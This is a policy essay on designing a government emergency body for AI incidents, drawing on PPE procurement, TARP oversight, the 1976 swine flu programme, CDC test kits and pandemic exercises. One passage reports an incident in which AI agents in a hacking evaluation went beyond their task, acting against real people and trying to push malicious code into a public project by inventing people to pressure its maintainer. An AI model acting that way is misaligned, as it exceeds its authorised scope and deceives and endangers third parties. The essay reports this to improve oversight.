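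In the government's programme to build ventilators, officials placed commercial specialists inside the design projects and had another department check some of the costs. The programme wrote off £143.1 million spent on designs and parts it did not use, but Hallett thought its processes suited its purpose, because everyone had accepted that some designs would fail. This supports the idea that a government can manage rushed work better when it has only a few projects to watch.

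Expertise mattered too. Bingham's specialists had spent their careers developing vaccines, whereas Andy Wood, who led the PPE buying team, told the Inquiry that he had no expertise in PPE. His team had few ways to tell a good offer from a bad one, so a minister's recommendation carried more weight.

Vaccines also had to pass an independent trial, so a well-connected company whose vaccine failed could not have supplied it to patients. PPE buyers, by contrast, generally couldn't check quality until the goods reached Britain, and the health department did not finish its checks until June 2023.

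Finally, the taskforce was lucky that its vaccines worked. If they had all failed, the public would probably have asked harder questions about a chair whom the prime minister had known since university and appointed without a competition.

An emergency body for AI would share features of both programmes. Like the taskforce, it would deal with a few well-known frontier developers. But after a large incident it might also receive hundreds of offers from security companies and consultants, some through ministers' offices, and it would have no equivalent of clinical trials to identify useless products.

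### Watching a bank rescue while it happened

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Congress authorised the US Treasury to spend up to $700 billion rescuing banks and other companies. The same law created two watchdogs, a special inspector general and a five-member congressional panel, but neither could block a payment.

The inspector general, a former prosecutor named Neil Barofsky, could subpoena documents, and his agents could investigate crimes and make arrests. One of their first big cases involved Colonial Bank in Alabama. The Treasury had approved $553 million for the bank on condition that it raise $300 million from private investors. Barofsky's investigators helped uncover that the private investment was a sham, and the Treasury never paid. Lee Farkas, the mortgage executive behind the fraud, was sentenced to 30 years in prison. By the office's own count, its investigations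 recovered more than $11 billion and sent about 300 people to prison, although other agencies worked on many of the same cases.

The congressional panel had weaker powers. It could hold hearings and ask for documents, but it had no subpoena power. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, chaired the panel, and it published a report every month. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for investments worth about $176 billion. That July it looked at warrants, which gave the government the right to buy shares in the rescued banks at a fixed price. The first 11 banks to buy back their warrants had paid only 66% of what the panel thought the warrants were worth. In later sales the Treasury received 103% of the panel's estimates. Publicity seems to have helped the Treasury get better prices, even though the panel had no power to compel anyone.

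Both watchdogs started late. Less than two weeks after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would invest $125 billion in nine large banks. By the time Barofsky took office in mid-December, the terms of those deals were fixed, so he could investigate what the banks did with the money but couldn't help the Treasury negotiate better conditions.

Britain had no equivalent inspector for PPE, and recovering money afterwards was difficult. The health department's fraud unit had about ten people and no formal role in purchasing. The department estimates that it lost £256 million to PPE fraud, and the unit had recovered about a quarter of that by December 2024. The Serious Fraud Office received 195 reports of suspected fraud involving PPE and test kits but has not prosecuted anyone.

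### How AI companies could capture the body

Capture by the AI industry could start with hiring. The people best able to investigate a frontier model have often worked for the company that made it, and may still own shares in that company. If it is private, they may be unable to sell those shares quickly.

An emergency body should limit how many specialists it takes from any one company, because an incident there would give them all a conflict of interest. Suppose the body has 12 specialists, each with recent ties to one of four developers. If the ties are evenly spread, an incident at one developer rules out three specialists. If half the team came from that developer, it rules out six, probably including those who know the model best. A conflicted specialist could still explain how to read the company's logs, as long as someone else decides how to respond.

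Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. Officials who depend on a company's permission have a reason to soften their criticism of it, and they may do so without noticing. A legal right of access would remove most of this pressure.

Companies also help to write the rules, through draft bills and a voluntary accord with the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's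 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Critics say large AI companies want rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using a warning about an AI-powered cyberattack to turn legislators against open-source models (Fortune, 2025). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

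Amodei had already rejected the idea that governments must choose between using regulation to concentrate AI in a few chosen companies and distributing it widely. He wrote that many people see regulation as a way to constrain corporate power. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly insisted that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. His June proposal for outside testing would apply only above a threshold of computing power. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the proposal would let the government block a model only for four named risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

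A size threshold answers part of the criticism, because a start-up below it would have no new costs. But a company about to cross the threshold would soon have to pay for audits that its larger rivals can easily afford, and the threshold wouldn't stop a company from shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic's own draft bill drew the opposite complaint from safety advocates, who thought it gave the government too little power. Legislators should look for both problems, because a company can benefit from rules that are too strict for its rivals or too lenient for itself.

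Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather let people sue AI companies for harm their products cause than have a government approve models. The threat of lawsuits could make developers more careful, but a lawsuit takes months or years and cannot contain an escaped model. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. For an emergency body, this would mean that officials write the triggers and the standard of evidence, and publish every company's comments on the draft.

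### Political capture and the Anthropic designation

Politicians can also capture an emergency body, by using it to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it can be to tell a security decision from a political one.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products might endanger national security. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how the dispute developed.

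In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

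The government's concern has some basis, because a supplier could disrupt a military operation by changing or restricting a model partway through. But the Pentagon used a security power against its own supplier while the two were in a dispute. If an emergency body could do the same, a developer in a contract dispute might fear that reporting an incident would give officials an excuse to shut down its model. It might then delay the report, and the body needs early notice more than anything else.

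One remedy is to bar officials who negotiate government contracts with a developer from taking any part in emergency orders against it. The law could also forbid officials to base an order on a company's public statements or the terms it offers its customers. Each order would need a short written finding that the same facts would justify the same order against any other developer. A court could then compare the government's treatment of different companies.

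### Safeguards and what they cost in time

The delays in the table are rough estimates for a body that has done the preparation.

| Safeguard | Preparation | Delay during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal, meaning that people with a conflict step aside | Each member declares past jobs, shares and family ties, and updates the list regularly | Minutes, or about an hour if a substitute has to join |
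| Published contracts and referrals | Software records each contract and who recommended the supplier | A few minutes for each contract |
| One set of criteria for all suppliers | Specialists agree on the criteria and test them in exercises | None, and probably some time saved |
| An inspector from the first day | The government appoints and clears the inspector and a small staff | None if the inspector cannot block decisions, but some staff time |

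If harm doubled every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, taking an hour to keep a conflicted official away from a shutdown decision would increase the harm by about 6%, which is tolerable. But vetting someone from scratch would take much longer. Bingham accepted her post on 6 May 2020 and received her appointment letter on 15 May. Nine days is more than four times the 52-hour time budget for the whole response, so an AI body has to vet its reservists before a crisis.

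The declarations must also cover every relevant part of government. The health department asked new PPE suppliers about connections with the department and its agencies, but not with the rest of government. An adviser to one company, Ayanda Capital, had served on a trade department advisory board, and a trade official vouched for him. Ayanda could truthfully declare no conflict, and it won a £252.5 million contract. An AI body that borrows staff from several departments should ask suppliers about connections with all of them.

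Officials can publish contracts after making a purchase, so publication need not delay it. In 2020 the health department had 30 days to publish each PPE award, but missed the deadline for 504 of the 535 contracts it had awarded by early October. Staff had to collect much of the information by hand, and Hallett wants software to do this automatically. An AI body might have to keep some contracts secret while a model was still loose, but it could show them to the inspector at once and publish them when the danger had passed. It should also publish referrals, including those that led to nothing, so that outsiders can calculate whether a minister's friends won contracts at a higher rate than everyone else.

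Using the same criteria for everyone would probably make the body faster. At its height, the High Priority Lane used 38 of the PPE Cell's roughly 508 staff (7.5%) to handle less than 3% of the suppliers. Those 38 were also among the most experienced buyers. A progress report from April 2020 warned that VIP cases were holding up better offers from larger manufacturers. Hallett recommends sending every supplier the same reply and directing them all to one portal. Ministers could still pass on an offer, but nobody would tell the assessors who had sent it. The final check on a supplier takes time, but from April 2020 the PPE buyers aimed to complete it within four hours for promising offers, and an AI emergency body could do it while its lawyers prepared the contract.

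The inspector should join the first call about an incident and see the same logs and messages as the incident commander, which would be less disruptive than demanding separate reports. During the pandemic, the health department's finance director complained that the Treasury's requests for information distracted people from buying equipment. The inspector could warn the commander about a conflict of interest or an inflated price and record the reply, but the commander would still decide.

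An inspector also needs protection from the government. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. An AI body's inspector should therefore send findings directly to the legislature throughout an incident, so that the government could not hide them by dismissing the inspector.

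## Preventing a fast but disastrous decision

An emergency body can be free of favouritism and still do great harm by mistake. It may act on a false alarm, respond too late to a real threat, choose a remedy that hurts people, or carry out a good decision badly. American health programmes have made all of these mistakes under pressure, and in July 2026 a British government institute accidentally caused an AI incident.

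### Acting on a false alarm

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It was related to the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 450,000 Americans. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met his vaccine advisers on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) later interviewed those involved for *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study requested by a new health secretary. Most of the advisers said they had privately put the chance of an epidemic at figures such as 2% or 20%.

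Those figures never reached President Gerald Ford. Sencer's memo described a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". That same morning, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

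Vaccination began on 1 October, although swine flu had not spread anywhere in the meantime. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in 11 weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped vaccinating on 16 December because the vaccine seemed to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that occasionally kills.

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that officials had to act in March, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. But officials did not yet have to decide whether to vaccinate anyone, and Sencer presented manufacture and vaccination as a single choice. His staff had a serious argument for this. A vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and they feared that air travellers would spread the flu across the country before a stockpile could be used. State officials who had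 doubted the programme said later that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak. If the pandemic had come, waiting would probably have led to more deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg still think the government should have made the vaccine but started injections only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

### Acting too late

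In 2020 CDC tried to make a Covid-19 test as quickly as possible, and its haste caused a delay. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January. CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory's leader asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Within four weeks CDC had sent kits to 110 public health laboratories.

The CDC sent out its first COVID-19 test kits before finishing the quality checks, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Staff were working from about four different versions of the checking procedure. NPR's *CDC Report* (2020) reported that a final check on 6 February had suggested the kit could fail 33% of the time.

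Within days, some laboratories found that the kits gave positive results when no virus was present. CDC scientists eventually traced this to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another (*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*). CDC had a working kit in laboratories by 28 February, about three weeks after the first one. Until then, laboratories that could not get their kits to work had to rely on CDC's own laboratory. If infections doubled every five days, for example, they would have grown about 18-fold in three weeks. But testing alone would not have stopped the spread, so nobody can say how much harm the delay caused.

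The lead scientist planned the kit, took part in every stage of making it and then had to find out why it had failed. CDC had a laboratory task force, but it only passed progress reports to the agency's leaders, who mostly wanted to know when the kit would be ready. Nobody outside the laboratory was responsible for asking whether the kit worked. If CDC had held back the shipment, it could have started looking for the fault sooner, and the state laboratories would have known not to count on the kit, though the kit would still have needed repair.

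### A remedy that does harm

By January 1977 the CDC put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one in 105,000 people vaccinated, 11 times the risk without the vaccine. The risk of death was about one in two million. Among 40 million people, those rates would produce roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The 1918 pandemic killed more than one in 250 Americans. Officials would have had good reason to accept the vaccine's side effects in a pandemic like that, but they could not justify them without one.

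Suspending a widely used model in an AI emergency carries similar risks, and several governments have or want the power to order it. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to draft 2,000 discharge letters a day, saving ten minutes on each. If a government suspends the model overnight, the hospitals need about 333 more hours of work every day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Doctors and nurses would most likely do that work, so patients would wait longer for beds and treatment. A hospital that also used the model to sort urgent referrals could miss a patient who needed help that day.

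Companies would have similar trouble, and some wouldn't expect it, because a firm may buy booking software without knowing that the supplier relies on a particular model. Someone who uses a model to write emails might switch to a rival in an hour, but software built around one model can behave unpredictably with another. The rival might also lack the computing power to serve a sudden rush of customers. During a cyberattack, a suspension could help the attackers if they were using a downloaded model while the defenders relied on the suspended one. Restarting can also take much longer than stopping, as universal credit claimants found during the six-day outage after the DWP attack.

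A suspension may also do nothing about the danger. Cutting off a model's customers would not stop a stolen copy or an agent running inside the developer's own offices, like the one in the Medicare breach. Officials therefore need to find out how the harm is happening before they choose an order. If the danger comes from a model's ability to act on the internet, the developer could disable that ability and keep the model available for tasks such as writing letters. If a new version is behaving badly, the developer could bring back the old one. It could also block suspicious accounts, or keep the service running for hospitals, though an attacker might have broken into a hospital's account.

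To use these narrower orders, the body needs to know who depends on each model. Developers know their direct customers but often don't know who those customers supply. A government could ask hospitals, banks and power companies to find out which models their suppliers use, and to keep a manual procedure or a second model ready for urgent tasks.

### A sound decision carried out badly

Reserving Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore factory before anyone had a working vaccine was a sensible gamble, but the company ruined far more than the 15 million doses first reported. Congressional staff found that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions*, 2022). Three months later, congressional committees added another 135 million, bringing the total to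 525 million (*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions*, 2022).

Officials had several warnings. In April 2020, before the government awarded the contract, its vaccine funding agency found "failure of quality systems" at Emergent's factory. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, reported untrained staff and poor separation between work areas. In June the FDA told the company that it was not ready for commercial production. Emergent started anyway in late July, and the government added $30 million to the contract that month.

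The subcommittee's Democratic majority had a political interest in criticising a Trump administration contract, but much of its evidence comes from inspections and the company's own emails. Just before an FDA visit in February 2021, Emergent employees removed tags that marked batches with possible quality problems. A consultant wrote that they did this "to avoid drawing attention". Production stopped from April to July 2021. The FDA eventually released more than 180 million of the doses made before the halt, fewer than four in ten by the subcommittee's figures.

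The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a mistake in how it carried out useful work. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven AI models could hack into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 test runs went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

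This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no system for monitoring the tests live and no tight limits on where the agents could go online. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved. An emergency body that runs a dangerous model to find out what the model did would first need live monitoring and tight limits on the model's internet access.

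### When the chance of harm justifies acting

A simple calculation can help a commander compare acting with waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* the share of that loss that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L × e > C.

Public health officials face the same trade-off at the start of an epidemic. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) explains that officials have to decide while the threat still looks modest. Acting will almost certainly do some small harm, while waiting might allow a much larger one.

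Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an AI system might cause £10 billion of damage and that suspending it would avert half. If 100,000 organisations would each lose £1,000 a day for two days, the suspension would cost £200 million. It would be worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real were above 4% (£200 million ÷ £5 billion). A ten-day suspension would cost £1 billion and raise the threshold to 20%.

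Adding a cheap, reversible first step changes which approach is best. Suppose the developer can cut the model off from the internet for 12 hours, at a cost of £10 million, while analysts establish whether the threat is real. If it is, officials suspend the model. Because the full suspension starts later, the two measures together avert 40% of the damage, rather than the 50% averted by suspending immediately. The table shows the expected gain from each approach, after costs.

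| Chance that the threat is real | Suspend at once | Take the first step, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£150 million | £28 million |
| 5% | £50 million | £180 million |
| 20% | £800 million | £750 million |

At 5%, an immediate suspension passes the test, but the first step does better because it usually avoids an unnecessary suspension. Suspending the model straight away is better only above about 16%. Below about 0.3%, even the first step is not worth taking. The first step's advantage depends on the analysts finding the answer in 12 hours. If the analysts learn nothing, the officials have lost half a day and face the same decision.

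### Where the calculation goes wrong

In this calculation, *p* is usually a guess. The advisers of 1976 had figures such as 2% and 20% in mind, which fall on opposite sides of the 4% threshold. They may also have been answering different questions. Some seem to have thought separately about whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. If the two were independent and each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500. In an AI incident, the chance that a model has escaped could be much higher than the chance that it will do £10 billion of damage.

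Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking each expert for a probability, then asking why the estimates differ. They found that doctors disliked this and thought it unprofessional to put figures on something they could not measure. But a vague answer can keep a programme going long after the danger has faded, because the answer does not change as the risk falls. In July 1976 Ford asked whether anything had changed, and his officials told him that the probability was still unknown, even though most specialists by then thought the danger was falling every week.

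A very large *L* can also justify almost any order. If someone persuades the commander that £10 trillion is at stake, the threshold in the example drops from 4% to 0.004%. The commander should ask what evidence supports the larger figure, and whether the proposed order would really avert half of a loss that large.

False alarms also do harm if they make people take the next warning less seriously. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real £10 billion crisis later, and a false alarm today would make companies slower to obey, so that acting would avert 40% of that loss instead of 50%. The false alarm would then cost another £300 million on average (0.3 × 0.1 × £10 billion). Including this cost raises the threshold for an immediate suspension from 4% to about 9%. But a body that ignores a real threat will also lose trust, which could lower the threshold.

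As far as Neustadt and Fineberg could tell, the swine flu programme did more damage to its organisers' reputation than to public confidence in vaccines. Journalists, doctors and members of Congress remembered it as a fiasco. When a later administration proposed a smaller flu programme, some senators scoffed that it came from the same people.

Officials could have prevented some of the damage by explaining beforehand that some people would die of unrelated causes soon after vaccination. In October 1976, three elderly people with heart disease died soon after receiving the swine flu vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained only afterwards that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. An AI body could similarly announce in advance that it will sometimes restrict a model for a few hours and find nothing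 wrong.

### A regulator that works alongside

The Covid-19 vaccine programmes kept decisions about safety separate from the people trying to get vaccines out quickly. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made those decisions. Companies normally submit all their data together after finishing their trials, but for Covid-19 vaccines the MHRA used a rolling review, in which companies sent each package of data when it was ready. Its chief executive, June Raine, told Reuters that separate teams had reviewed the laboratory research, trials and manufacturing in parallel. By the time the final trial results arrived, the teams had already examined much of the other data.

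The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Day 1 Transcript* (2025) records that its expert evidence found no loss of safety or efficacy from this process. MHRA (2025) naturally says the same of its own work. The approval was also narrow, allowing companies to supply only identified batches (MHRA, *FOI release*, 2021), so the regulator could allow one batch without committing itself to the next.

An AI body could give a similar role to a small technical review team that does not report to the incident commander. The team would see the logs as they arrived and assess whether they showed a threat, whether the proposed order would stop it, and whom the order would hurt. A judge could then concentrate on whether the order was legal. The AI Security Institute could supply reviewers, but not if its own staff were running the investigation. The institute has recognised this problem in its own case and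 plans to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the July incident.

The reviewers would need the power to block some orders. The FDA could stop Emergent's doses from reaching patients, but its warnings in the spring of 2020 did not stop the company from starting production. An AI review team should be able to block an irreversible order, such as deleting a model's only copy, unless people would die while the commander answered its objection. For orders that officials can easily undo, the team could just record its advice.

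### Dissent, records and a rule for stopping

At the March 1976 meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Alexander was so mild that other advisers barely remembered him raising the question, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not encourage him or another doubter to say more.

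An emergency body for AI crises should hear objections even when the people who hold them are not forceful. It could name one person on each shift to argue against the proposed order, and require the commander to answer the main objection in two or three written sentences. The role of objector should rotate, because colleagues may stop listening to someone who objects every time. An assigned objector may still be less convincing than someone with real doubts, so the commander should also ask whether anyone else disagrees.

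The answer belongs in a decision log, along with the time, the evidence, each expert's estimate and the assumptions behind the order. Neustadt and Fineberg found that the swine flu plan depended on many unwritten assumptions. Officials had assumed that one dose would protect each person, but children needed two doses of a particular type of vaccine, and there was enough for only one child in 12. They had also assumed that ordinary contracts would settle who paid for side effects. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress had to pass a law making the government responsible. With a list of assumptions, officials could have checked in July which ones still held.

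There also has to be only one current version of the log. WHYY's *Early CDC coronavirus test came with inconsistent instructions, cost U.S. weeks* reports that the CDC, in its own review, called "inadequate document control" the fundamental problem with its test kit. During an AI incident, two teams working from different lists of affected computers could easily cut off the wrong ones.

Alexander's question also shows how to write a stopping rule. Before issuing an order, the commander should write down what evidence would end or change it and when someone will check. For example, an order to disconnect part of a data centre might lapse after 24 hours unless analysts had found a copy of the escaped model there. The commander would then need new evidence to continue the order, but could let it end without having to admit a mistake. Risky work done before a crisis needs a review date too. The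 AI Security Institute could have reconsidered open internet access each time it received a more capable model.

A badly written rule can cause a false alarm. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, two Canadian doctors blamed the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to Inside Story. They argued that the organisation had removed severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared, and that the virus met only the new definition. A trigger for an AI emergency should therefore depend on likely harm as well as spread. It could start minor steps automatically but, for major ones, only require officials to meet and decide. Neustadt and Fineberg saw some value in an automatic trigger even for mass vaccination, because it would have protected the decision from election-year politics.

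### Whether the checks would cost lives

Critics of such checks can point out that people die while officials review documents. The United States began vaccinating the public six days after Britain, and Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, acknowledged that the American process took longer (Medical Xpress, 2020). The delay mattered because thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 each day that winter. But Britain also had an independent regulator, which was faster partly because much of its review ran alongside the trials.

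The same approach would help in an AI incident. Suppose a technical review takes eight hours. If it starts only after the commander has chosen an order, it lengthens the 52-hour time budget to 60 hours. If harm doubles every 12 hours, as in the earlier examples, that delay increases the harm by about 59%. If the reviewers start when the first logs arrive and need only one more hour after the commander chooses, the increase is about 6%.

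Officials can also carry out most of the other protections while the response is under way. A clerk can keep the log while the commander talks, and the dissenter can prepare an objection while lawyers draft the order. The commander can write the stopping rule in a few minutes. Months before anyone needs to suspend a model, officials can identify the hospitals that depend on it.

A few checks have to come before the action. CDC needed to finish testing its kits before mailing them, and Emergent needed to make sure its factory was clean before producing vaccine there. An AI body would similarly need to confirm that an order names the right model and the right computers. That might take 20 minutes, which would add about 2% to the harm at the same rate of growth, but it could prevent the body from switching off a hospital's computers by mistake.

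## Rehearsing the body, and closing it or handing it on

A test email sent one evening to Services Australia's tip-off inbox could have shown, long before OpenAI's message arrived, that staff opened the inbox only once a day. British and American officials ran large exercises before Covid-19 that revealed many of the weaknesses the pandemic later exposed, but most of those weaknesses were still there when the virus arrived.

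### Four kinds of exercise

| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, or tabletop | Talk through an imaginary crisis for a few hours | Vague triggers, missing powers, two agencies that each expect to lead | Whether the plan would work |
| Command post | Staff their real control rooms while organisers feed in events | Overloaded commanders, lost messages, slow approvals | Whether anyone could carry out the orders |
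| Live drill | Do the work with real equipment | Expired passwords, tools that fail, logs nobody can read | Steps too dangerous or costly to stage |
| Unannounced call-out | Answer a call they did not expect | Who picks up, and how soon they can start | Everything that happens afterwards |

A live drill for loss of control could use a harmless program that copies itself only between computers rented for the drill. Responders and the cloud company's night staff would have to find and cut off every copy. Using a real model would be riskier, as the AI Security Institute's accident in July 2026 showed.

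Unannounced calls are easy to make, but a few successes prove little. If the duty officer answers 12 monthly calls in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, because even at that rate 12 straight successes would happen about one time in 20. A year of successful weekly calls would lower that upper limit to about 6%.

The caller must also make clear immediately that the call is a test. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an unannounced drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

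### Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Exercise Cygnus was a three-day command post exercise held in October 2016, with more than 950 participants from the British government, the health service and local emergency planning. It included four simulated meetings of the COBR crisis committee. The scenario was a flu pandemic in its seventh week that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

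According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 without mentioning that main conclusion, and their committee never met again. They handed the work to a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the EU without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

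The Inquiry found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without the Brexit planning, though the planning did take people away and several witnesses blamed it. The planning also had some benefits, since the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and learned more about the supply of medicines.

Cygnus was flawed too, because its scenario began in week seven and nobody had to try to stop the virus from spreading. A smaller exercise that February, Alice, had come closer to the problem Britain would face. It concerned MERS, a coronavirus disease, and participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and officials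 completed neither of those two.

The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had applied the lessons of such exercises. That is plausible, but finishing the Cygnus list alone might have helped mainly with hospitals, social care and deaths. The ideas for containing a coronavirus came from Alice, and few people knew about them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022.

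An AI exercise could repeat the mistake in Cygnus by opening with a model that has already escaped. Some exercises should instead begin with one odd line in a developer's logs, when containment is easiest and nobody is sure anything is wrong.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) built up in stages to Crimson Contagion, a large pandemic exercise in 2019. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists a discussion among the department's staff in January, another in Chicago in April, a federal seminar in May, and the exercise itself, a four-day command post exercise, in August. In the scenario, tourists had carried a new flu out of China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

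Participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what, and the government had not set aside enough money for a severe pandemic. The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times investigation reported by HuffPost.

The administration had much less time than the British government, though. The exercise ended on 16 August 2019, and doctors confirmed the first American Covid-19 case five months later, in January 2020. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated that same month. Congress could hardly have provided new funding by then, but officials could have settled who was in charge. If a problem can be fixed without new funding, an emergency body should fix it within weeks of the exercise, without waiting for the final report.

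American agencies have no standard way of reviewing an exercise. A paper published by the National Academies lists fear of legal liability among the barriers to useful reviews. Participants may speak more frankly if they know the published review will describe failures without naming who was responsible.

### Exercises for an AI crisis

The American government held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA ran it, and OpenAI and Nvidia also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario's details. It later held a second exercise and used both to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, according to its *Joint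 Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

CISA was rehearsing for attacks on AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a discussion in which participants played American government departments and other national security bodies that had received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. The players then learned of signs of foreign interference, and later of a report that China might have developed an AI system with general human-level ability. They had to choose a response before they knew which of these things were true.

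The most informative published results come from RAND, which ran its exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

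The officials could not independently check what FlowGPT's developer told them about its risks. They were also reluctant to act against a company they had publicly backed, because that would mean admitting a mistake. The downloadable model then removed what leverage they had, since restricting one company would no longer stop the attacks. They could not decide which organisations to protect first, because nobody had assessed how exposed hospitals, power companies and government systems were. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help.

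These results come from three small groups and one scenario, and the organisers chose problems they already considered important. All of these AI exercises were also discussions, so they can show that officials need a developer's logs, but not how long it would take to get them outside working hours.

### Britain's capabilities assessment

An audit can cover more ground than an exercise. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports on the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which compared the government's preparations with the worst emergencies it considers plausible. Officials held sessions on 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated red team to challenge the official answers.

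The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal, so the public can't tell what the problems were or whether anyone has fixed them. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called most current plans out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. An AI-assisted attack could easily cause several at once.

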